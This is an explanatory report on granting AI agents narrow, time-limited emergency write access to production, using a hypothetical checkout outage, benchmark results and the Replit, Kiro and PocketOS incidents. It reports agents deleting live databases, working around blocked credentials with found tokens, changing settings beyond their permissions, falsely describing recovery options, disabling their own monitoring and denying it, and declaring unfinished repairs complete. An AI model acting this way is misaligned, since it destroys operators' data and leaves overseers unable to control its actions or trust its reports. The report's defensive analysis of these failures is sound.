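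### When the agent should stop changing things

The agent made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 runs, more than half of the total, and 966 of those runs (59%) passed. Agents that made a correct change took a median of 3.3 minutes to make the first one.

Of the 672 runs that failed despite including the whole fix, 340 failed only the outcome gate. Sometimes the agent declared the repair finished while a queue was still draining or a restart was still under way. More often, the agent hadn't cleared damage left by the fault, such as a backlog or duplicate records.

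Another 329 runs failed a safety check, often because of something the agent did after its repair. In 38 of them, the agent fixed a connection pool and then raised its size above the permitted maximum. The shop's agent could make the same mistake if the checkout were slow to recover and the agent decided that 400 connections might work better than 200.

Fu and colleagues could track what the agent did next in 1,569 of the runs with a full fix. Runs in which the agent changed nothing more did better:

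| What the agent did after making the whole fix | Runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing more | 638 | 69.6% |
| Made further changes | 931 | 53.0% |
| Made fewer than five read-only checks | 518 | 63.4% |
| Made five to eight read-only checks | 444 | 65.6% |
| Made nine or more read-only checks | 607 | 52.3% |

This supports ending write access once the fix is in place. An agent without write access can't raise a pool it has already repaired, but it can still watch the service and report a problem.

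The comparison doesn't prove that the further changes caused the failures. An agent has little reason to change anything else once it sees the service recover, but it will keep trying if it sees errors continue, and such a run is more likely to fail whether or not the extra changes do any harm. Runs with nine or more read-only checks also passed less often, even though reading a measurement rarely breaks anything. The agents probably checked more because something already looked wrong.

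Harder tasks could also cause both more changes and more failures. The researchers partly ruled this out for a related measure, the delay between the last correct change and the declaration, by comparing runs of the same task. In 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, agents that declared within two minutes passed more often than those that waited at least five. The average difference was 20 percentage points. But a long delay can also be a sign that the repair isn't working, and the researchers don't report the same comparison for further changes.

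If the further changes caused the whole difference in pass rates, then without them the 931 runs would have passed at the same rate as the others, and about 155 more would have succeeded. The pass rate for all 1,569 runs would have risen from about 60% to 70%. To measure the real effect, researchers could remove write access from a random half of the agents as soon as they had made the whole fix, then compare the results.

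Besides that comparison, the 38 runs with an oversized pool support ending write access, because they show directly how a later change can spoil a repair. Ending access also protects the shop if planted text misleads the agent after the repair. The drawback is small, because the agent can ask for access again.

The agent will sometimes need to ask a person for help, because production has no reference solution to check a fix against. Twelve of the 20 tasks had more than one fault. In 595 runs of those tasks, the agent made only part of the fix, and in 549 of those runs it declared the job finished. Only 15 of the 595 passed. If the shop's checkout had a second fault, the agent would need to keep reading the measurements, notice that errors were continuing and ask a person to decide what to try next.

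Narrow permissions would stop most of the unauthorised changes. Fu and colleagues have details for 439 of the 448 failures in which the agent changed something off limits:

| What the agent changed | Failed runs | Would access to one setting prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A setting in a different part of the system | 261 | Yes |
| A neighbouring setting | 70 | Yes |
| A protected database server setting | 51 | Yes |
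| The right setting, to a value outside its limits | 57 | No |

Limiting access to the approved setting would have blocked the change in 382 of these runs (87%). The other 57 are a reason to check the value as well as the setting. Some of the runs would still have failed, because blocking a bad change doesn't repair the system.

The agent should keep its read access after the repair. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes how Claude Code diagnosed and fixed database incidents in a live messaging system at a large technology company. In all five incidents that depended on several operations running at once, the agent couldn't see some of the information it needed. Its wrong guesses were reasonable given what it could see, but each one used up a full deployment. An agent that lost its read access along with its write access would have to guess in the same way if the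 checkout failed again at 02:50.

### Several faults at once

The shop has one fault, so if the checkout recovers after the pool change, the change probably worked. Overlapping faults make this much harder to judge, since errors can continue after a correct repair or stop because someone fixed something else. SRE-Marathon, the stress test with about sixty faults in an hour, shows how badly agents can do in those conditions.

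Roughly six faults were active at any time. An agent earned credit for linking each fault to the right alerts, finding its cause and repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, almost entirely from the first two. A fixed runbook that used no AI repaired the most faults while they were active, at 2.4%. The best AI agent repaired 2.3%.

Agents also changed services outside the incident they were working on. In the worst case, 34.9% of the actions by ReAct, a simple agent, affected such services when it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 21.7% when it ran on Kimi K2.5, the other model tested. The test's access rules confined agents to the test system but let them act on any service within it. Granting write access separately for each incident, and only to the affected service, would have blocked many of those actions.

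Some agents left users worse off than if nobody had acted. The worst, which planned its repairs in a single model call, increased the harm to users by half, though the same design slightly reduced the harm when it used the other model.

Tian and colleagues also describe a case in which Claude Code ran out of time because it tried the wrong repairs first. It found the faulty service, but then made two configuration changes that didn't help and proposed a patch that the access rules rejected. It made the correct repair, rolling the service back, only two minutes before the test removed the fault, and the service didn't recover in time.

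The scores also reflect the limits of the test. The researchers chose two cheaper models to keep each run below $8. Each agent could work for at most 110 seconds at a time, about once every two minutes, and the faults lasted only four to twelve minutes. The shop's repair, which came 23 minutes after the checkout failed, would have been too late to count.

Agents did much better in shorter runs with fewer faults, which stayed in place until the end. The ReAct agent on Kimi K2.5 repaired 50% of faults when there were five and 18% when there were ten, compared with 0.6% in the full test. Those runs differed in other ways too, so the number of faults doesn't explain the whole difference.

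Both tests predate OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, so current agents probably do better. One update can make a large difference, as in Incident-Arena, where Claude Opus 5 passed 36% of its runs and Opus 5.5 passed 54%.

A model with a better average score can still fail on a particular fault, though. On one Incident-Arena task, GPT-6 Astra passed all 15 of its runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed none, even though its overall score was almost as high. The shop should test its agent on its own likely faults, including a pool that is too small, and repeat those tests whenever it changes the model.

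### Closing the checkout incident

The evidence supports a short closing procedure. The agent makes one change, other systems and people check it, and the agent loses its write access as soon as the repair has passed. At the shop, it would look like this:

| Time | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 02:32 | Save the current state | Access system |
| 02:33 | Set the pool to 200 | Agent |
| 02:33–02:38 | Watch the checkout under load | Monitoring system and agent |
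| 02:38–02:41 | Restart one checkout server and check again | Engineer |
| 02:41 | End write access and keep read access | Access system |
| Before the next deployment | Copy the fix into the source | Agent proposes, engineers approve |

The saved state should include the pool size, the version of the checkout software, the number of connections in use and the current error rate. The access system should save this state where the agent can't edit it, before releasing the agent's credentials. Without that record, an engineer undoing the repair may have to rely on the agent's account of what it changed.

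Going back to the saved state is not always sensible. Returning the pool to 20 would bring back the shop's original outage. That would still be the right choice if 200 connections were about to bring the database down, because a database failure could affect much more than the checkout. But if the database is healthy and the checkout is still failing, the agent should leave the pool at 200 and call the engineer. The approval should state when to roll back, so that the agent doesn't have to work it out while errors are rising.

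The agent should then make only the approved change. If it also restarted a service and cleared a cache, the checkout might recover without anyone knowing which change had worked, and the shop would have three changes to check and possibly undo. Once the pool is at 200, the shop can narrow the agent's access further. The separate check on the value should now accept only 20, so that the agent can undo the repair but not try 400.

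For the next five minutes, the monitoring system compares the checkout with its normal behaviour before 01:55. It should count completed orders as well as errors, because a checkout that nobody can reach produces very few errors. It should also track database load and the number of connections in use. The waiting orders may keep the checkout slow for a minute or two after the repair, so the agent should leave the setting alone if the queue is shrinking.

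Five minutes is long enough to see whether the checkout has recovered, but not whether the repair will last. The original fault took 15 minutes to bring the checkout down, from 01:55 to 02:10. A problem that occurs once an hour has a one in twelve chance of appearing during a five-minute watch. Traffic is also probably lighter at 02:33 than at midday, so the shop could send test orders to put more load on the checkout.

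The engineer next checks that the repair survives a restart. Suppose the checkout runs on several servers, and each one reads the pool setting when it starts. The engineer takes one server out of service, restarts it and checks that it loads the new value before sending customers back to it. If it loads the old value, the agent changed the setting only in the running software, and the repair will disappear as the other servers restart. The engineer should then correct the stored setting before anyone restarts another server.

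The agent can't do the restart because its access covers only the pool setting. This is an advantage because someone other than the agent then tests the repair. If a restart is too risky during an emergency, such as restarting the only copy of a database, the engineer should make a copy and test the repair there, or record that the repair is untested and test it at the next planned restart.

At 02:41 the repair has passed both checks, so the access system ends the agent's write access. The agent shouldn't decide when to end it, because agents in the tests often misjudged whether they had finished. The access system should also list the agent's remaining permissions, so that the engineer can see that none of them allows a change. If the checkout hadn't recovered by 02:41, write access would still end at the 02:47 time limit unless the engineer extended it.

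The agent keeps its read access and continues to watch the checkout, at least through the first busy period of the morning. If errors return or the pool starts to fill, it pages the engineer and proposes another change. It would have to request write access again, but the engineer would have a diagnosis to work from.

The outage may also have damaged some records. Between 02:10 and 02:33, a customer could have paid for an order that the shop never recorded, or paid twice after retrying. In Incident-Arena, agents left this kind of damage behind in 507 failed runs. The shop's agent can't read the orders, so someone in the payments team should compare them with the payments. Any corrections should be a separate change with its own approval, because they involve different data and can usually wait until morning.

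The last step is to copy the fix into the source, meaning the stored files the shop uses to build and configure production. Engineers often repair a live system directly because a normal deployment takes longer, but the next deployment replaces the live settings with those in the source. If the source still has a pool size of 20, that deployment will bring the fault back, and another outage of the same length would cost a further $11,500.

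Whether the source needs correcting depends on how the 01:55 change reached production:

| How the pool was cut | What the source contains | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Through a normal deployment | 20 | Change the source to 200 |
| By hand on the live system | 200 | Confirm the value and record the repair |
| By an automated tool | Possibly 200 | Correct the tool's rule, or it may cut the pool again |

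An automated tool is the hardest case because it could reverse the repair at any time. Some deployment tools compare the live settings with the source every few minutes and undo any difference. If the shop uses such a tool, the shop may have to correct the source during the emergency or pause the tool until the source is correct.

The agent can prepare the correction to the source code, but it shouldn't have permission to approve or deploy it. A second engineer can review the one-line change in the morning. Until then, the shop should block deployments of the checkout and name the person who will lift the block. Otherwise, an engineer unaware of the incident could release an unrelated update at 09:00 and cut the pool to 20 again.

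Before making the pool size of 200 permanent, the reviewer should ask whoever changed the setting at 01:55 why they did it. The change may have been a typing mistake. If it was meant to protect an overloaded database, the shop may need a smaller pool or a larger database, and it can plan that as a normal change while the checkout runs on 200 connections.

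## Outages in which an agent had production access

The shop's agent had write access to one setting for about nine minutes. In three well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, agents with far wider access deleted live data or systems. All three cases began as ordinary work and became emergencies only after the agent acted.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a platform on which people build apps by describing them to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build a front end for a database of business contacts. He had worked with the agent for nine days, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post that quotes Fast Company. He then told the agent to freeze the code. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during the freeze.

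The platform used one database for the app's draft and live versions, so an agent working on the draft could also change live data. Lemkin's team hadn't realised this, according to SaaStr. The team had also given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but nothing outside the model enforced them.

The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. He recovered the data himself, although Fast Company credits Replit with the recovery. He posted about the deletion on 18 July and had the data back by 23 July. The app was a demo, but it held real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

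Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. In its current documentation, Replit describes an agent that reads live data through a read-only copy.

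Some people put more of the blame on Lemkin. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Reading the documentation might have saved him some worry, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent.

The agent said it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. This explanation is weak evidence of what happened, because the agent was also wrong about the rollback. If the explanation is roughly true, the agent mistook an empty result for a fault and tried to repair it. A company that has just lost data should have a person check the recovery options instead of relying on the agent's account of them.

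### Kiro at AWS, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, stopped working in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026, cites four people familiar with the matter. They said the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro's task was to fix a bug in Cost Explorer, according to flyingpenguin's critical blog post *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*.

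Kiro was using an engineer's access. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions. They also said the engineer didn't need the second person's approval that was normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It argued that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual change. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

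A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". The flyingpenguin post argues that Amazon's reply confirms the main facts while playing them down.

Both sides could be right. The engineer's permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why the agent chose it or whether anyone agreed to it. Either Kiro asked first and the engineer approved deleting a live environment, or it didn't ask, presumably because someone had changed the default. Amazon's reply doesn't settle which happened, and a company would need different safeguards for each case.

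Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about a second, earlier outage. Employees said it involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI coding tool. Amazon publicly called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But it had told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances", and that the earlier incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. These statements are compatible if the earlier incident was internal.

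Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access and gave staff more training. Amazon blames the access settings, but the peer review requirement also adds the check by a second person that employees said was missing.

This is the closest of the three cases to an incident repair, because the agent, Kiro, was fixing something in production. But the interruption followed Kiro's changes, and neither side describes an earlier outage or emergency access.

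The 13 hours give a realistic value for D, the extra damage from a wrong fix. If the shop's agent had spent 13 hours rebuilding the checkout, the shop would have lost another $390,000. Waiting 12 minutes for the engineer would have lost it $6,000, so the agent would have been justified in acting alone only if the chance that its fix was wrong was below 6,000 / 396,000, or about 1.5%.

### PocketOS, April 2026

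PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds, according to founder Jer Crane in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task on a test copy of the system.

The agent ran into a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed an API token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete production storage. The agent wrote afterwards that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test copy.

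The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Euronews (2026) reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that PocketOS got its customers working again from a three-month-old backup. Railway recovered the missing data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

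Crane blames both suppliers. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, but its agent broke its own written rules. Railway deleted a production volume without asking for confirmation and had stored the volume's backups inside it. Crane also argues that every Railway token had full permissions.

Railway disagrees on the last two points. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but that its website didn't make it obvious which to choose. He also says that Railway keeps separate offsite backups, and that a flaw in the old deletion route made them look unavailable.

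Crane still seems right that PocketOS needed a token limited to specific operations, so that one for managing web addresses couldn't delete storage. A project token only limits where software can act. Railway is right that the data survived, but Crane couldn't have known that on the Saturday, when Railway couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS also had no recent copy of its own.

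People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used a direct route that deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route and now also delays deleting the backups. This may be the best change any of the companies made, because it works no matter who sends the command and doesn't depend on anyone noticing the mistake beforehand. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

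### Other cases from 2026

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test one, according to the Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Backups restored only part of the data. The PocketOS agent had made much the same mistake three months earlier.

In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent reportedly had access to the "production server", which may mean a server for television production. The risk is similar, but this isn't clearly a case of an agent repairing a live service.

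Amazon's shopping site had a series of outages in March. In one, customers couldn't check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 users reported problems, according to Fortune (2026). Ars Technica's 2026 article *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* reported that an internal briefing note listed "novel GenAI usage" without established safeguards among the contributing factors.

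Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, that the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let an engineering team's error spread too far. According to CNBC, as cited in a later Fortune (2026) article, someone deleted the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. Staff may have been correcting a mistake or removing an embarrassing sentence.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one of the outages involved inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki. The agent apparently gave the advice and people acted on it. An agent can therefore contribute to an outage without any write access, and a second approver who reads the same wiki may not catch the error. The live records linked in the shop's approval request are a better check.

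### Which controls would have stopped the damage

| Control | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Missing. Read-only access to live data would have stopped it | Missing. A narrower role would probably have stopped it | Missing. A token for web addresses only would have stopped it |
| Second approver | Lemkin had forbidden changes, but nothing enforced this. Enforced approval would probably have stopped it | Missing, according to employees. A reviewer would probably have questioned the deletion | Missing. A reviewer might have believed that the volume was a test copy |
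| Ban on deletion | Missing. It would have worked only if it covered records as well as whole databases | Missing. It would have stopped the deletion that employees describe | Missing. A ban would have stopped it, and a delay would have made it reversible |
| Tested backup | A backup existed, but Lemkin didn't know that he could use it. A test would have shortened the loss | Unclear. A tested way to rebuild might have shortened the 13 hours | PocketOS had only an old one. A recent copy elsewhere would have shortened the outage |

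Of the four controls, narrow scope and a ban on deletion work best. Either would probably have stopped the damage in all three cases, and neither requires anyone to be awake. A second approver is less certain to have helped, particularly for PocketOS, where the agent misunderstood what it was deleting and would probably have repeated the mistake in its request. A backup can't prevent a deletion, but it is the only control that still helps when the others fail.

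The database or hosting service needs to enforce a ban on delete commands, whatever software sends them. Azure's and AWS's agents refuse to run delete commands, but that protects a company only while an agent goes through the supplier's own tool. The PocketOS agent sent its command straight to the hosting company.

### When an agent meets a restriction

When its credentials failed, the PocketOS agent looked for others. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) documents the same tendency more widely. It covers cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, and in most of them Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

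In the same month, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

These reports suggest that the shop's read-only agent at 02:18 had write access in practice if any file it could read contained a database password. Settings files and logs often contain passwords, and an agent investigating a fault reads them first. The shop should search everything the agent can read for working credentials and remove them before relying on a read-only account. OpenAI's cases are another reason to keep the agent out of the monitoring system, since an instruction such as "make this alert less noisy"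 could lead it to switch the alert off.

### No emergency was under way

The three main cases show what can happen when an agent has wide access and nobody else has to approve its changes. An emergency procedure can easily create both conditions. However, none of the cases involved a declared emergency, a break-glass account or a time limit on access, so they aren't evidence of how well emergency access works for agents.

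An emergency could also make such mistakes less harmful. An engineer is usually watching the system closely during an outage and would probably notice a deletion within minutes. A mistake also does less further damage to a service that is already down, except to its data. The shop's checkout was earning nothing at 02:18, but its order records were intact.

The cases don't show how often agents cause damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents did harm without an attacker, but it leaves out repairs that went well, and Cyera sells data security products. Large outages also happen without agents. Microsoft's Outlook was down for most of 13 November 2026 because of a bug in a fix that the company had released in July, and Microsoft said that AI agents were not involved (Woodruff, 2026, *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*).

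Companies may learn the most about emergency access from an outage that hasn't happened yet. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects teams to put agents on call and the agents to handle many incidents well. He predicts that they will then meet a complex failure they are unable to fix, and that instead of calling a person, they will keep trying repairs that make things worse. He expects the people who eventually join to have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed since, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

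This is a prediction, but it fits the test results in which agents kept making changes after a correct repair. It is also a good reason to give engineers one command that ends every agent's write access at once, and to have them practise it. The shop's 15-minute limit is the fallback if nobody remembers the command.

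## Reviewing the change after the event

By morning the shop's checkout is working and the agent no longer has write access. But only one engineer has examined the repair, and she approved it two minutes after answering her phone. The shop still needs a retrospective review, in which someone examines the emergency change and the access granted for it, then accepts the result or orders more work.

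### What a review should establish

A review of an agent's emergency change should answer six questions:

- Was there an emergency?
- Did the agent need the access it received, and was that access as narrow as the repair allowed?
- Did everything the agent did serve the repair?
- Did the repair work?
- What should the company undo, and what should it make permanent?
- Who accepts the result?

The reviewer should judge the decision to declare an emergency by what people knew at the time. If the checkout had recovered by itself at 02:35, declaring an emergency at 02:10 would still have been right. A successful repair doesn't show that the declaration was justified, because an agent can make a good change that could have waited for the weekly board.

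The reviewer judges whether the agent had too much access by comparing what it could have done with what it did. An agent that could write to 50 settings but needed to change only one had too much access, even if it behaved well. The company should narrow the role before the next outage. The reviewer should also count reads and failed attempts among the agent's actions. A command that the access system refused shows what the agent would have done with wider access.

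It can be hard to tell whether a repair worked. After the restart in Microsoft's 3:47 a.m. example, the agent reports that memory use has fallen from 94% to 42% and marks the incident as resolved. But a restart clears a service's memory regardless of what filled it, so memory use would probably have fallen by a similar amount even if the fault remained. A restart had already "resolved" a similar problem in January, so the reviewer should check the memory graph again several hours later.

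A repair can also restore a service while weakening its security, as when the Azure agent in the earlier demonstration reopened public access to a database. A reviewer who checks only whether customers can buy things again will miss this kind of problem. NIST recommends checking after a change that any affected security controls still work as intended.

### The post-mortem is a separate job

In a post-mortem, a team works out why the system failed and how to prevent another failure. At the shop, the team would examine why anyone could cut the pool by 90% without a warning, and why 15 minutes passed before an alert. In the retrospective review, the team decides whether the shop should accept what the agent and the engineer did in response. An agent can repair a fault flawlessly even if nobody ever explains it, and a team can find the cause of an outage without noticing that the agent still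 has write access.

Under the EU's cybersecurity rules for cloud, data-centre and managed-service providers, published on EUR-Lex, a provider that can't follow its normal change procedure because of an emergency must document the result of the change and explain why it couldn't follow the procedure. Finding the root cause is part of a separate post-incident review, which the provider carries out "where appropriate". A small emergency change may therefore need a record but no review.

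Many teams run post-mortems without assigning blame, so that people describe their mistakes frankly. A change review has to end with a named person's decision, and an engineer who expects that decision to count against her may say less. The simplest solution is to review the change first, on the next working day, and hand the record to the people running the post-mortem.

AWS warns that companies often file the documents from post-incident reviews without changing any runbook or system. The same can happen with change reviews, so each follow-up should have an owner and a due date.

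### What the rules require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to the software research programme of that name) covers banks, insurers and other financial companies. Its technical details are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024). Under Article 17 of that regulation, these companies need procedures for documenting an emergency change, reassessing it and approving it once it is live. The same applies to workarounds and patches. So it seems a bank must still approve a fix afterwards, even if its on-call manager agreed to it during the night. The article sets no deadline for this approval.

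Article 17 also requires the people who approve changes to be independent of those who request and implement them, to prevent conflicts of interest. An agent that proposes and applies a fix can't also approve it. The shop's engineer has a similar problem, because she approved the pool change and then restarted a server to test it. On a strict reading, somebody else should give the later approval. The regulation doesn't apply to an online shop, but the separation is still a good idea.

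Article 21 requires financial companies to grant emergency access only as people need it, withdraw it without undue delay once it is no longer necessary, and be able to identify who did what at all times. The European Commission allows shared accounts in exceptional cases, but only if the company can still hold someone accountable for what happens through them. A reviewer can check each of these in the access log.

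In the United States, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* lets emergency accounts bypass the normal authorisation process because organisations need them quickly. The system should disable or remove these accounts automatically after a set period, rather than when an administrator chooses. NIST exempts accounts of last resort, such as Microsoft's lockout accounts, because they have to remain available.

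The configuration controls in the same NIST catalogue cover unscheduled changes. They call for organisations to keep records of changes and review the associated work, and they include an optional check for unauthorised changes. Each organisation decides how long to keep the records and how often to run the check.

FedRAMP, the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, normally requires providers to announce their largest changes at least 30 business days ahead. Its *Significant Change Notification* (2026) allows them to skip that notice in an emergency, but they must supply all the usual material afterwards and complete an appropriate assessment. The material includes the reason for the change, a copy of the impact analysis, and the approver's name and title.

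FedRAMP sets no separate deadline for reporting emergency changes. For ordinary changes, providers must report the largest kind within five business days of finishing them and smaller ones within ten. Routine changes, such as tuning a service's performance, need no notice. A provider could argue that resetting a connection pool is routine even if the outage was severe, so a company can't rely on the notification rules to trigger its own review.

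Cloudaware's *AC-2(2) Automated Temporary and Emergency Account Management (M)(H)*, a software vendor's copy of a FedRAMP security requirement, requires providers to disable emergency accounts within 96 hours of their last use. This limits access, for far longer than the shop's 15 minutes, but sets no deadline for review. The 96 hours restart with each use, so an agent that used its emergency account every three days could keep it indefinitely.

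Companies therefore have to set their own review deadlines. For a change made by an agent, the next working day seems right, because the engineer still remembers what she saw and the company can correct the source before a deployment undoes the repair.

They also have to decide which changes get a review. At VCU Technology Services, the full change board evaluates the emergency changes that went to the emergency board, and the requester and approver decide whether to involve the emergency board. The people responsible for a change therefore help decide whether the full board reviews it. An agent should not have that choice. The company can prevent this by having the access system open a review whenever it issues emergency credentials.

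### The evidence an agent leaves

An agent's run can leave better evidence than a person's night at the keyboard, provided that the company collects it from the right places. The reviewer needs five kinds:

| Evidence | Where it should come from | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Approval record | The approval system | Who approved which change, and when |
| Credentials issued | The access system | What the agent could change, and for how long |
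| Commands and results | The systems that received the commands | What the agent did, and what it tried to do |
| Telemetry, meaning measurements of the running service | The monitoring system | Whether the service recovered |
| Written account | The agent | What the agent reported, and the reasons it gave |

The reviewer's main job is to compare these records. At the shop, the engineer approved a pool size of 200 and nothing else, so the credentials should cover only that setting, the command log should contain one write, and the telemetry should show more than 20 connections in use soon afterwards.

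A mismatch between what the operator approved and what the credentials allowed matters even if the agent did nothing wrong. The two should match on AWS, according to the guide that Takayama quotes. If the credentials allowed more, the agent or the service made a mistake when drawing up the limits, and the same mistake could do damage next time.

The systems' clocks also have to be synchronized. NIST recommends combining logs from different systems into one trail, with timestamps consistent enough to put events in order. The shop's engineer approved the change at 02:32 and the agent made it at 02:33. If the database's clock were two minutes slow, it would record the change at 02:31, before the approval.

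Evidence is getting harder to collect as agents work in more systems. According to its *Document history*, AWS added guidance on 20 November 2026 for agent actions in GitHub, GitLab, Azure DevOps, ServiceNow and PagerDuty. A reviewer who reads only the AWS log may not see what the agent changed in those services.

Many companies keep their change tickets and incident records in ServiceNow and PagerDuty. An agent that can edit those records could alter the evidence used to review its own changes. It should be able to comment on a ticket but not change the approval, times or priority.

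### Why the agent's own account needs checking

Agents have given false accounts of their work, including in the Replit case. Their accounts can also be wrong without hiding anything, for example when a model writes its summary from an incomplete record of the run and leaves out a failed command. In the Incident-Arena experiment with the recurring database fault, agents reported success because their test happened to work.

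NIST warns that a person with privileged access who is being audited can stop the logging or alter the records. It recommends letting only a few people manage the logs and storing them on a separate system. For stronger protection, it suggests storage that nobody can overwrite, or requiring two people to agree before anyone deletes a record. The same risk and safeguards apply to an agent, which can switch off logging as easily as it can run any other command.

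AWS's agent keeps a journal of every reasoning step and action. AWS points out that the agent can't modify an entry afterwards, so planted text can't make it hide what it did. But an entry can be false when the agent first writes it, so while the journal is good evidence of what the agent wrote at 02:18, the reviewer should rely on CloudTrail and the database's own log to establish what it did.

Microsoft's audit trail for its Azure agent has five fields: the agent's identity, the exact operation, the time, the trigger and the result. The trigger is the diagnosis that led to the action, and the result includes the agent's own check that the fix worked. Both depend partly on the agent's judgement, so a reviewer should check them against the monitoring system.

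The company should also keep that trail in a resource group where the agent has no role. The agent's commands go into Application Insights, an Azure monitoring service. According to Microsoft, an agent with the Contributor role on a resource group can manage everything in that group, although it can't run delete commands. If the logs are in the same group as the checkout, the agent might be able to change how much Application Insights records.

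Even protected logs leave things out. The European Commission tells financial companies to consider staff reports as well as logs when they look for unusual activity. The shop's logs would not show why somebody cut the pool at 01:55, so the reviewer has to ask.

### Letting another AI read first

An agent can produce far more log entries than a person wants to read. Another model can do the first reading, but a short script can handle some of the checks, such as whether the agent changed only the approved setting, to the approved value, before its access expired at 02:47. A script gives the same answer every time and won't follow instructions planted in a log.

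A model is useful for judgements that are hard to write as rules, such as whether each read had a plausible connection to the fault, whether the agent's account matches the command log, and whether a stated reason fits what happened next. It is probably best to give the model the raw logs before the agent's account, because a fluent explanation could otherwise influence how it interprets everything else.

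An AI reviewer is much worse at detecting missing information. It may not detect that a log is missing if nobody has specified which logs should exist, and it can't account for a colleague testing the checkout that night. It may also repeat the first agent's mistakes, especially if both run on the same model. It should therefore be able to flag a session for attention but not to close one, unlike the bot that closed most of the firefighter logs at the Indian conglomerate.

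The shop can measure how much the model's first reading misses by adding an unrelated action to a copy of an old log and checking whether the model flags it. As with repairs, about 22 successes in a row would give 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 13% of such actions. The real miss rate could be higher, because the test covers only the kinds of action that somebody thought to plant.

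A model could draft most of the review, but a named person should still make the decision, because a model can't take responsibility for it. The reviewer may have to phone a colleague, weigh a security risk against another outage, or commit the company to a week of extra work. If the decision turns out badly, somebody has to be able to explain it to customers or a regulator.

The record should also identify the software that helped with the review. NIST's guidance on releasing information allows automated reviews if only approved tools perform them. A company could borrow that rule and record the model and version that did the first reading, along with the name of the person who decided. If the company later finds that one version missed something, it will know which reviews to reopen.

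The reviewer may simply accept the model's assessment. To reduce this risk, they should read every write command and every flagged entry in the original log, plus a few entries the model classified as harmless.

### How much time reviews take

Suppose a full review takes 45 minutes: ten to gather the records, 15 to read the log, ten to talk to the people involved and ten to decide and write it up. A company with 12 emergency changes a month then spends nine hours a month on reviews, while one with 80 spends 60 hours, or a week and a half of one person's time. Agents can move a company from 12 changes towards 80, because they will make repairs at night that people would not have got up to make.

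At 12 a month, the company should simply review everything in full. At 80, it has to choose:

| Approach for 80 changes a month | Hours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of every change | 60 | Few companies will keep it up |
| Ten-minute review of every change | 13 | No time to read a long log or ask anyone a question |
| Full review of the 16 riskiest and six others chosen at random, and five minutes for each of the remaining 58 | 21 | It depends on a good ranking of risk |

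In ten minutes, a reviewer can compare the approved value with the live one but can't read dozens of commands. A reviewer who tries will probably end up reading the agent's summary instead.

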